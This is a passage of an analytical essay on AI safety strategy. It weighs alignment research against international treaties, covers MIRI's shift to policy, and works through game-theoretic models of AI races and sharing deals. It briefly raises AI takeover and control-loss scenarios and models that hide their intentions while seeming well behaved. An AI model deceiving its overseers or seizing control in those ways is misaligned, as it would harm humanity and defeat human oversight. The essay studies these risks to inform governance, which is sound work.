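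A temporary halt avoids much of this, provided it ends. FEE notes that the central governments of federations such as the United States, Canada and Australia have gained much power over time, and an international inspectorate might too. Governments could reduce that risk by agreeing at the start on what inspectors may examine and what would end the halt. These limits could fail, but member states would keep their own armies and could leave, so they would have far more protection than the citizens of a world state.

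The fear of tyranny applies more strongly to a single international project with the only superintelligence, because whoever controlled the project might be able to control everyone else. It applies at least as strongly to plans that avoid treaties. If one company or country builds superintelligence first and uses it to stop all others, the result is a singleton that most of the world had no say in creating. Bostrom acknowledged that a dominant superpower could, in theory, provide all the global governance his hypothesis calls for. Anyone who opposes an AI treaty for fear of tyranny should worry more about a race whose winner could gain that much power.

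## How these judgements shaped AI safety priorities

In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues explained that MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had concentrated on Friendly AI because of two objections to Bill Joy's call for global restrictions on dangerous technologies. First, a ban would give up the enormous benefits that well-designed AI could bring, such as curing diseases and lowering the risk of nuclear war. Second, those benefits, together with the advantage that AI would give to whoever had it, would make a restrictive global treaty "difficult to enforce".

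The first objection is unrelated to coordination and would count against a permanent ban even if every state were certain to obey it. The second is roughly the simplest form of the argument that people should work on alignment because states won't keep an agreement. Yudkowsky and colleagues still thought somebody should start studying how countries could cooperate on AI and avoid an arms race that the least careful competitor might win. But their institute was too small to do all the research they listed, and it put Friendly AI first. In 2013, Tomasik also ranked Friendly AI ahead of cooperation.

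### A model of the choice

Alignment is difficult too, so the difficulty of a treaty can't settle the matter. A small model shows what else does. Let *c* be the chance that coordination buys a useful amount of extra time, *a*₁ the chance that alignment succeeds with that time, and *a*₀ the chance that it succeeds without it. Then

chance of success = *c*·*a*₁ + (1 − *c*)·*a*₀.

Diplomacy tries to raise *c*, and technical research tries to raise *a*₀. One more percentage point of *a*₀ adds 1 − *c* points to the chance of success, while one more point of *c* adds *a*₁ − *a*₀. Here are two people with different (invented) opinions:

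| | Hopeful about alignment | Gloomy about alignment |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | 5% | 10% |
| *a*₁ | 60% | 50% |
| *a*₀ | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of success | 50.5% | 9.5% |
| Value of one more point of *a*₀ | 0.95 points | 0.90 points |
| Value of one more point of *c* | 0.10 points | 0.45 points |
| First value divided by second | 9.5 | 2 |

The hopeful person should prefer a point of *a*₀ unless a point of *c* is more than nine times as easy to get. For the gloomy person, a point of *c* only has to be more than twice as easy to get.

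Almost all of this difference comes from their views on alignment. If the hopeful person doubled *c* to 10% and changed nothing else, the ratio would fall only from 9.5 to 9. If they kept *c* at 5% but adopted the gloomy person's views on alignment, it would fall to 2.1. So people can have good reason to move from technical work to policy without becoming more optimistic about treaties.

In the model, a low *c* is also not in itself a reason to avoid working on treaties, because going from 5% to 6% adds as much to the chance of success as going from 50% to 51%. The case for working on a treaty depends on whether more work would change the odds. Another diplomat will achieve very little if the treaty is unlikely because it goes against the basic interests of powerful states, but the first few people might achieve a lot if it is unlikely because hardly anyone has tried.

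Cost can therefore reverse the ranking. Suppose $10 million buys either 0.1 points of *a*₀ or 0.3 points of *c*. The hopeful person gets 0.095 points of success from technical research and 0.03 from diplomacy. The gloomy person gets 0.09 from research and 0.135 from diplomacy. At these prices, the hopeful person should fund research and the gloomy person should fund diplomacy. Nobody knows the real prices, and most of the practical disagreement is about them. Someone who is gloomy because alignment research keeps failing will probably also think that each point of *a*₀ is expensive.

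### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI went through a similar change. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and its first aim was to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk and careful reasoning. In 2013 it began to focus on "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of how an ideal decision-maker would reason, and in 2017 it moved towards more engineering-heavy research.

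At the end of 2020, Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, reported that the 2017 programme had largely failed. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They spent the next two years looking for something better, and in late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he couldn't see a way out through hard work alone.

In 2023, MIRI settled on a new plan that made public communication and policy its top priority. Harlan Stewart (2024) wrote in MIRI's newsletter that the organization adopted it because it had become more pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment in time, and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments might agree to stop the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time.

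The first reason came partly from MIRI's failed research and partly from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that were better than some MIRI staff had expected. In an autumn 2023 poll, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI within nine years.

MIRI hadn't expected politicians to take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as they did. Yudkowsky's TIME article calling for a moratorium was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week, and Stewart notes that it led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In December 2023, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a forum in the US Senate, where the majority leader began by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday.

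It now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep reckless people from getting them. If governments weren't ready for that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to stop dangerous projects later.

MIRI still thought that its policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. In the model's terms, *a*₀ had collapsed and *c* was still small. The reaction to the TIME article probably mattered more as evidence of how far a campaign could change *c* than as evidence of *c* itself.

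The halt that MIRI wanted was also very demanding. Yudkowsky and Soares thought that people shouldn't attempt alignment until they had found ways to make some people much smarter, perhaps by running copies of human brains on computers. One reader who welcomed the new strategy replied that this technology was many decades away. A government might be much more willing to give ordinary researchers five more years than to wait for brain emulation, so *c* depends heavily on what people want to do with the time.

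One MIRI staff member published a dissent, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and that more of it should aim to help regulators. MIRI partly did this by starting a technical governance team, with two people at first and plans for five to eight. The team has since drafted a treaty. Another reader feared that MIRI would fail to influence politics and would discourage people from doing technical research, which would lower *a*₀ and leave *c* unchanged.

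### The growth of governance work

The number of technical AI safety researchers kept growing, but non-technical work, which includes governance, policy and advocacy, grew faster. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 100 on non-technical work. For 2025 he estimated about 600 and 500, so the non-technical share had risen from 25% to 45%. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) puts the growth of non-technical work since 2010 at roughly 30% a year and finds that it sped up around 2023.

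These figures are rough. McAleese counted people at organisations he recognised as working on AI safety, which leaves out many academics. He listed 25 people at a Cambridge centre, but a researcher there guessed that only about a quarter of its work was relevant. His 2025 list also included about 85 people in government offices in Brussels, London and Washington. Their jobs show that governments had become interested in AI, but not that people who fear extinction had changed their minds about what to work on.

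Governance research had begun well before 2023. In 2018 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*. He divided the subject into the technical landscape (what AI might be able to do and when), the politics of AI (how governments, companies and others would compete or cooperate over it) and ideal governance (what institutions they should aim for). Relations between rival states were central to his agenda, whereas Yudkowsky and colleagues had given them part of one paragraph.

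After 2022 some people changed their strategy as well as their research topics. A reviewer of Grace's essay on slowing AI wrote that they and many others had made slowing AI a much more common goal around the time the essay appeared, though it was hard to tell how much the essay contributed. The reviewer was uneasy that campaigners were gaining support with arguments about jobs, copyright and disinformation, because those arguments would also count against many useful technologies unrelated to extinction.

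Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the large AI safety funder Open Philanthropy, left it in 2024 for a think tank. He wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he valued the think tank's knowledge of international affairs and its distance from his usual network. He later joined Anthropic, and has since argued that many AI developers don't believe in the risks and don't want to slow down, so they would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew. He thinks a company at the frontier can do good by inventing safety measures that are cheap enough for its rivals to copy. This is the old case for technical work, except that the first safe developer no longer has to control everybody else.

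### Does alignment research make the world more dangerous?

The model assumes that technical research is harmless and that an aligned AI means a safe world. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) disputes both assumptions. He argues that alignment research speeds up the development of AI because it makes AI easier to sell. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare an AI's answers and developers train it to produce the kind those people prefer. Paul Christiano and others developed the technique as a step towards alignment. It also made ChatGPT polite enough for the public, and ChatGPT's success set off a much more intense race.

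Nielsen's second argument is that superintelligence would be dangerous even if people kept control of it. He imagines a doomsday cult asking an AI to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. An aligned AI would refuse, but the techniques for building it would also help others build one that wouldn't. Removing safeguards can be cheap. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars adapting an open model to be much more helpful with dangerous viruses. Nielsen worries about a version of Bostrom's black ball that is cheap and easy to make.

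To add this to the model, suppose an aligned AI leads to a safe world 90% of the time if states have coordinated, but only 30% of the time if they haven't. With the hopeful person's other figures, raising *a*₀ by one percentage point adds 0.95 × 0.3, or about 0.29 points, to the chance of a safe world. Raising *c* by one point adds 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.39 points. So someone who expects alignment to go fairly well can still have good reason to put governance first.

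Nielsen also thinks alignment will get plenty of money without help, because companies need their products to behave and will pay for the research. He calls it "market-supplied safety". He would rather people worked on what the market doesn't supply, such as new institutions, defences against dangerous technologies, or a slowdown. He suggests researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds up abilities elsewhere in society. He admits he can't see a complete plan, and says he desperately hopes he is wrong about the harm alignment researchers are doing.

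Steven Byrnes answered that if one AI will end up in charge of the world, its goals matter more than anything else. Nielsen accepts that alignment would then be necessary, but he expects others to supply it. Commenters on a forum discussion of Nielsen's essay raised other objections. One argued that nobody was stopping the race and that alignment research was the only organised attempt to make its result friendly to humans. Another said that better institutions and defences only delay the danger, while a fully aligned superintelligence could protect people permanently. A third pointed out that AI might not need a new weapon to kill everyone, since AIs that ran enough robots and infrastructure could cut off what people need to live.

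Companies pay for alignment research that produces behaviour customers and regulators can see.

Nielsen's argument is therefore strongest against research that makes today's products more pleasant to use. It is weaker against research on whether a model is hiding its intentions, because a model that only seems well behaved may sell as well as one that is. Companies may fund too little of that research, particularly if the results could give them a reason to delay a product.

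Recent events support both sides. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the two companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Better alignment methods would probably get those models to market sooner, as Nielsen would expect. But the companies still haven't solved the problem, despite enormous budgets and a strong commercial reason to solve it, which makes it hard to argue that the market is supplying enough alignment work.

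### Staying at the companies or leaving

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, took a job at Anthropic in late 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and says that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He thinks the only workable excuse for trying is that someone else would build it anyway. He would like states and companies to remove that excuse through "capability restraint", which includes agreeing to slow or halt development of the most advanced AI.

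Carlsmith went to Anthropic anyway, to help decide what character and values its models should have. He thought that his background suited him to that work, and that most pauses are meant to allow time for safety research. A company can also support restraint by sharing evidence of danger or backing regulation. He worried about the number of safety researchers already at Anthropic, and that a salary and shares might affect his judgement. He chose technical work without believing that coordination was hopeless, so we can't infer people's views on treaties from their jobs.

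In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) describes colleagues who feel trapped because they expect less conscientious people to replace them if they stop, but may take part in enormous harm if they carry on. He is optimistic that engineers can build the tools needed to manage the pace of AI, but he thinks political will is missing, as is legal protection for companies that might break competition law by agreeing to hold back. He also doubts that the public will demand restraint while it can't see what the companies are doing, so when he wrote, he was about to join METR, an independent group that assesses AI systems.

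Benton published this in September 2026, two days after another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning of human extinction. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that important staff still at the company publicly supported his view. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention to AI risk then surged and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

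In October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) asked safety-minded researchers to leave these companies. He argues that their work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes comes second to shipping the next model. He rejects the claims that the United States must beat China and that each company must beat its rivals, because none of them is ready to build AI safely. He recognises that staff have information and resources that outsiders lack.

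But Bengio doesn't expect governments to regulate AI sufficiently in time either. Much of his alternative is technical. His non-profit, LawZero, is trying to design AI that is safe from the start, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He differs from Carlsmith mainly over where researchers should do their technical work. Bengio has also joined Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, and about 400 other scientists in calling for an international regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

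By November the argument inside the companies had expanded to whether to keep future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all, according to more than two dozen people who spoke to Mills. Some thought researchers could fix the control problem, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests. These accounts are anonymous, so they show that the debate is happening but not how many employees take each side.

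### Other explanations for the technical focus

Pessimism about treaties may explain why the field began with alignment, but so may its founders' skills. MIRI was trying to build AI before Yudkowsky thought AI was dangerous, so when he changed his mind, the obvious next step was to build a different kind. He published his argument about local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies roughly five years after MIRI turned to alignment. He may have believed it earlier, but the dates are consistent with his having chosen alignment out of interest and later justified the choice with pessimism. Nielsen suspects that many later researchers also chose alignment because it suited them and they thought they could make progress on it.

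Neglect explains less of the preference for technical work over governance. Bostrom's point that a small budget goes further in this field than in work for peace is a good reason to study AI risk, but not to choose technical research over AI treaties, which hardly anyone was working on in 2010 either. In 2022, McAleese counted three technical researchers for every person in non-technical work, so neglect would have been a reason to favour governance.

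Some people may have stayed away from governments for fear of feeding a race. A general who hears that AI could decide the next war might conclude that he needs it first. This motive is hard to document, because people who want to avoid attention have little reason to publish their thinking. Warnings about AI can certainly feed a race, though. Nielsen quotes an essay in which Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman published it a few months before he co-founded OpenAI.

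Ties to AI companies can't explain how the technical focus began, since MIRI chose alignment years before DeepMind or OpenAI existed, but they may explain part of its later growth. Nielsen argues that as companies spend more on alignment, people start to mistake its size for its importance. Friendly relations with companies also made some people reluctant to campaign. Yudkowsky, for example, once worried that spreading fear about AI would alienate the leading laboratories. But Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta accounted for only about 90 of the 645 technical researchers on McAleese's 2025 list. The count of 90 is probably too low, but it suggests that employment at these companies doesn't fully explain the technical focus.

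The best evidence that beliefs about coordination mattered is that MIRI reversed its priorities after revising its views, though it had the same founder and much the same skills in 2023 as in 2020. But this is not a clean test, because MIRI's hopes for alignment fell as its hopes for an agreement rose, and judging by the model, the fall alone could have caused the reversal. Most likely, the founders' skills started the technical focus, pessimism about treaties helped sustain it, and company money later expanded it.

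### Was the pessimism self-fulfilling?

If everyone believes an agreement is impossible, nobody prepares one, and the lack of progress seems to prove them right. Suppose *c* would be 2% if nobody worked on an agreement and 12% if two hundred capable people did. Given the gloomy person's views on alignment, those two hundred people would raise the chance of success from 5.9% to 10.4%. But if the first twenty made no visible difference, newcomers would think the cause hopeless and choose alignment instead, so the field would never reach two hundred.

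These judgements may have delayed research on how to design and verify an agreement, but they are much less likely to have determined what governments did. McAleese's 2022 estimate put the whole field at only about 400 people, and the United States and China had their own reasons to compete. MIRI was wrong about how the public would react in 2023, and it could have tested its expectations sooner. But people were reacting partly to ChatGPT, which they could try for themselves, and the same campaign might have failed in 2010.

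The belief does more damage among people who are building AI. A company that expects its rivals to keep building will keep building too, which gives those rivals a reason to continue. Bengio quotes Coxon's description of "this atmosphere of almost resignation" at Anthropic, in which staff accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible. If most people in the race feel this way, some may be continuing only because they expect the others to.

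Karnofsky's view of the other companies implies that doubt about whether rivals would stop is not the main problem. If many developers don't believe in the danger, they would carry on even if they were sure that their rivals would stop, and pessimism about them is accurate. His view is harder to hold about the heads of the leading companies, who called for a slowdown in September 2026, though they may not mean what they say, and other developers didn't join them. Benton's point about competition law suggests that governments could easily learn more by giving companies legal permission to agree on limits and seeing which of them use it.

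## Do the incentives of rival states allow restraint?

Some developers would keep building even if every rival stopped, while others keep building only because their rivals do. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, these are two different games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. States in a prisoner's dilemma will keep an agreement only if they would suffer for breaking it, whereas states in an assurance game mainly need to trust each other to keep it.

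### One race, two games

Suppose two states are deciding whether to race to superintelligence. A sole winner gets 100 units of whatever it values, the loser gets 20, and each side gets 60 if both hold back. If anyone races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. If both race, each wins half the time, so each can expect an average of 60 if there is no catastrophe. The average results for one side are:

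| | The rival races | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You race | 60(1 − *p*) | 100(1 − *p*) |
| You hold back | 20(1 − *p*) | 60 |

If your rival holds back, restraint is the better reply once 100(1 − *p*) falls below 60, which happens when *p* exceeds 0.4. At a risk of 10%, racing gives you 90 if your rival holds back and 54 if it races, while restraint gives you 60 and 18. Both sides therefore race and get 54 each, although they would get 60 each if both held back. At a risk of 50%, racing gives you 50 if your rival holds back and 30 if it races, while restraint gives you 60 and 10, so your best choice is to do whatever your rival does.

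Evidence of danger can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but it won't end a race that has already started. If the rival is racing, you get 60(1 − *p*) by racing and 20(1 − *p*) by holding back, so racing is better at any *p* below 1. This assumes, as Grace's game does, that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer did add danger, and one racer alone created a 10% risk, racing would still be better unless your joining raised the risk above 70%.

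We can also calculate how much trust restraint requires. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when *q* > 2(1 − *p*)/(3*p*).

| Risk of catastrophe | How likely the rival's restraint must be |
|---|---|
| 40% or less | No likelihood is high enough |
| 50% | More than 67% |
| 60% | More than 44% |
| 80% | More than 17% |

These are very high risks, and many people who fear AI would put *p* well below 40%. But the 40% threshold depends on how much states gain from joint restraint. If they could hold back from superintelligence and still enjoy most of AI's benefits, so that joint restraint gave each of them 90, a state would do better to match its rival's restraint at any risk above 10%. The designers of an agreement can therefore make it more stable by letting states keep more of AI's benefits, without persuading anyone that the danger is greater.

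As in Grace's game, restraint requires both governments to believe in the danger. If one doesn't, a worried rival that knows this will race too. Shulman and Armstrong expected the powers with the most optimistic estimates, or the most cavalier attitudes, to be most likely to take the lead.

### What makes a race more dangerous

The example treats *p* as fixed, but racers partly choose the risk by deciding how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out a fuller version of the race model that Bostrom used in *Superintelligence*. It works like this:

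- There are *n* teams. Each has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1.
- As in Bostrom's version, the team with the highest score (capability minus safety) builds the first AI.
- That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The number *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

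In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε if the team wins, and each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that number is 1 or more, teams choose full safety. Teams are therefore less careful when there are more of them (higher *n*), when they dislike each other more (higher *e*), and when capability matters less compared with taking risks (lower μ).

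Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Conditions | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| The same, but less enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
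| The same as the first row, but five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| The same as the first row, but capability matters less (μ = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Risk never falls from left to right in these rows, which is the danger of information that Bostrom described in *Superintelligence*. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, but a weak team usually loses to a stronger and more careful one. Disaster is then likely only if every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, even two very strong teams will cut corners on safety if they see that their capabilities are close. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, so with *e* = 1 a lead of 0.1 means a 90% chance of disaster.

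There are exceptions. When enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. If teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams can also reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team.

The model also leaves out luck, since the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed this by making a lead in performance only improve a team's chances. How much it improves them depends on a number *m*, which they call decisiveness. If two teams have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

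e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718…, not enmity. With a lead of 0.2, a team wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 98% of the time if *m* is 20.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that allowing for luck largely reverses the earlier result about information. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless races are highly decisive, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less hard. The researchers quote Albert Einstein, who said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. They also found that a race is more dangerous if the loser's carelessness, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster.

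AI could fit either version. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works. If superintelligence mainly requires more compute and steady improvements to current methods, news that a rival is close could be dangerous. If it requires a new idea that could come from anywhere, openness is probably safer. Governments may also be wrong about how close the race is. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and a government that wrongly believes its rival is just behind has the same reason to cut corners as one that is right.

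Enmity is easier to influence than luck. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects, which would also reduce the number of teams. In the first two rows of the table, halving enmity cuts the risk from 42% to 23% when everyone's capability is known. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found a similar benefit from lower enmity in a different model. When rivals were only moderately hostile, the one behind didn't use a risky technology unless it caught up with the leader.

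Diplomats could therefore reduce the danger without halting AI development, and perhaps without any formal limit on it. However, a project open only to one side's allies could increase hostility between the two sides.

### Is a race self-defeating?

People who want the United States to race often say that it has no choice. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that states with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over those without it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions behind this view for the sake of argument. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that states are rational, understand this, and care most about their own survival. They argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous even for the leading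 state.

A rival that understood the importance of superintelligence would have good reason to attack the leading state's project before it was finished, which is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The leader could avoid this only if the rival hadn't noticed that importance, if the leader could hide its project, or if the rival thought it might win. But an unaware rival gives nobody a reason to race, and a project that needs enormous data centers is very hard to hide. A rival that expects to win must be close behind, which leaves the leader no time to spare for safety. If the rival can steal the leader's work, it keeps up, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

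A leading state that avoided war might still lose control of its AI. A decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve very suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress or intervene in time. Sudden improvement would also leave researchers the least time to develop new methods of control. If the state did keep control, the few people in charge of the AI would have a decisive advantage over their own country as well as foreign ones, so an American victory could end American democracy.

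Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They give each side a payoff of 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one cooperates, one side gets 2 and the other gets 0. Their table gives the 2 to the side that cooperates, which would make restraint the best choice even against a racer. That contradicts their text, so they probably swapped the two numbers. If the racer gets the 2, a state should cooperate when it thinks the chance that its rival will cooperate is greater than one in nine. This is why they say that verification could be "far from perfect".

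The one-in-nine figure depends entirely on how much better joint restraint is than racing. In the earlier example, a state that put the risk of catastrophe at 50% needed to be 67% sure that its rival would show restraint. Katzke and Futerman are right that inspectors don't have to catch every violation, but we can't work out from their numbers how many violations inspectors could miss.

They also describe a case in which a rational state would race. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, so it prefers the 10% risk. An agreement would change this preference only if it brought the chance that China builds superintelligence below 10%.

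The result would also change if the United States thought losing was less bad than extinction. When discussing whether an atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. If American leaders thought Chinese dominance was only half as bad as extinction, the two options in the example would be about equally bad.

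The assumption that AI would give one country a decisive advantage is doubtful, for the reasons Fearon gave about hidden submarines and mobile launchers. Katzke and Futerman don't expect the first developer to dominate if AI spreads gradually through the economy, and in that case much of the case for a race disappears. Countries would still compete for better AI, though, and might reach superintelligence without deciding to race for it.

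Governments may also be less consistent than the second assumption requires. A leader can believe that superintelligence would bring military dominance and still trust the country's engineers to control it. The threat to democracy won't deter dictators, and a leader who expects to control the AI might welcome the extra power, though any ruler should worry about a coup by the people who run the AI.

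Restraint is also harder because AI is profitable long before it is superintelligent. Shulman and Armstrong warned that it would be politically very hard to give up enormous near-term benefits to avoid a distant danger. Katzke and Futerman reply that a treaty could cover only superintelligence projects, which they think would be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI. But the companies that say they are working towards superintelligence are now doing so largely by improving the general-purpose models they sell. Limiting the most advanced models would immediately cost them money, so joint restraint is worth less to them than Katzke and Futerman's model implies.

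Their argument works best as a reply to someone who accepts both assumptions and concludes that racing is prudent. It is less reliable for predicting what governments will do, because many leaders may believe in the prize but not the danger.

### Sharing the benefits to buy restraint

Making losing less painful would also change the incentives. In the two-state example, suppose the winner gets 70 and the loser 50, instead of 100 and 20. Restraint is then the better reply to restraint once the risk exceeds about 14%, down from 40%. At a risk of 50%, restraint is the better choice if a state is more than about 17% sure that its rival will hold back, down from 67%.

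A promise to share the winnings is hard to believe, though, because a state with a decisive advantage could break it with impunity. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) looked for a deal that both sides would keep for as long as the race lasted. They took the idea from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and get help with civilian nuclear technology.

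In their model, two states make AI discoveries over many rounds. Each discovery brings an immediate benefit and has a small chance of being the breakthrough that decides the race. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the deal, the trailing state stops its research, and the leader gives it one older discovery each time it makes a new one. If either state breaks the deal, both race from then on. The trailing state saves the cost of research, and both states suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

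A deal in which the leader pays the laggard to stop may collapse before it begins. As the leader moved further ahead, it would have less to fear from a renewed race and might eventually stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would resume the race while it still had a chance, and the leader can predict that too. Sharing technology instead keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always start racing again.

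If the immediate benefits of AI are small, a laggard that is far enough behind won't race, sometimes even without a deal. If those benefits are larger and much depends on the final breakthrough, a deal may work only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning, while a leader three or more discoveries ahead prefers not to share because it will probably win anyway. Both keep the deal only when the gap is two discoveries. When Stafford and Trager made losing the race less harmful, the deal failed at every gap because the leader no longer had enough reason to prevent a race.

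They also tested two kinds of cheating, one in which the laggard could research in secret and one in which the leader could hide its discoveries. Some deals still held under each kind. A laggard might decide that a small chance of winning wasn't worth the cost of secret research and the loss of free technology.

The United States and China would find this kind of deal hard to arrange. If China is only months behind, it has already made, or soon will make, most of the older discoveries that the United States could offer. China would also have to accept that the United States would reach the breakthrough first, which it is unlikely to do if it expects to be at America's mercy afterwards. And when the immediate benefits of AI are too high, the model allows no deal, whatever the gap between the rivals. That may be the case now, since AI already has great commercial and military value.

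The deal doesn't stop anyone from building superintelligence, either. It leaves one developer under less pressure, which helps if that developer uses the time to make its AI safe. It is therefore closer to a negotiated version of the safe-lead plan than to a halt. A treaty that restrained both states could still use part of this approach by promising each a continuing supply of something valuable, such as medical AI, that would end if that state cheated.

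### Best effort, total effort and weakest link

With more than two states, the outcome also depends on how their efforts combine. Barrett classified global public goods on this basis. Suppose three states put 9, 5 and 1 units of effort into some protection.

| Kind of good | How much protection the world gets | Who can increase it with one more unit | Incentive problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | 9, the largest effort | The state already doing most | Each capable state hopes another will pay |
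| Total effort | 15, the sum | Any of them | Each gains by leaving the work to others |
| Weakest link | 1, the smallest effort | Only the state doing least | Nobody gains by doing more than the weakest |

When safety depends on the total effort of all states, the result is often a prisoner's dilemma, because each state has a reason to free-ride. When it depends on the state that contributes least, the situation is more like an assurance game. Suppose each state loses 1 for every unit of effort it contributes and gains 2 for every unit the weakest state contributes. Each state then does best by matching the lowest contribution among the others, so they could all settle at 9 units or at 1.

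One good team could discover an AI safety method, but every developer who could build a dangerous system has to adopt it, which makes adoption a weakest-link problem. The best developer may not want to share its method, particularly if the method also makes a rival's AI more useful. Blomquist and colleagues list this entanglement of safety and capability among the main obstacles to cooperation. They also note that cooperation on safety depends on a few key decision-makers, because so few countries develop the most advanced AI. This makes adoption easier, since most countries can't yet be the weakest link.

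### Experiments on avoiding a catastrophe

States may find it easier to cooperate if they know exactly where disaster begins. Barrett argued in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that if crossing a known threshold would be terrible enough, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". A country that did less than its share would push every country past the threshold, including itself.

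Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested what happens when the threshold is less clear. They had 500 students in Germany play a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Each contributed chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, every player lost €15. The players first proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, neither of which was binding, and then chose how much to contribute.

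Some groups knew that they needed exactly 150 chips. The others knew only a range centred on 150, from which a computer picked the number at random after they had contributed. If each of the ten players spent €6 on 15 chips, the group would reach 150.

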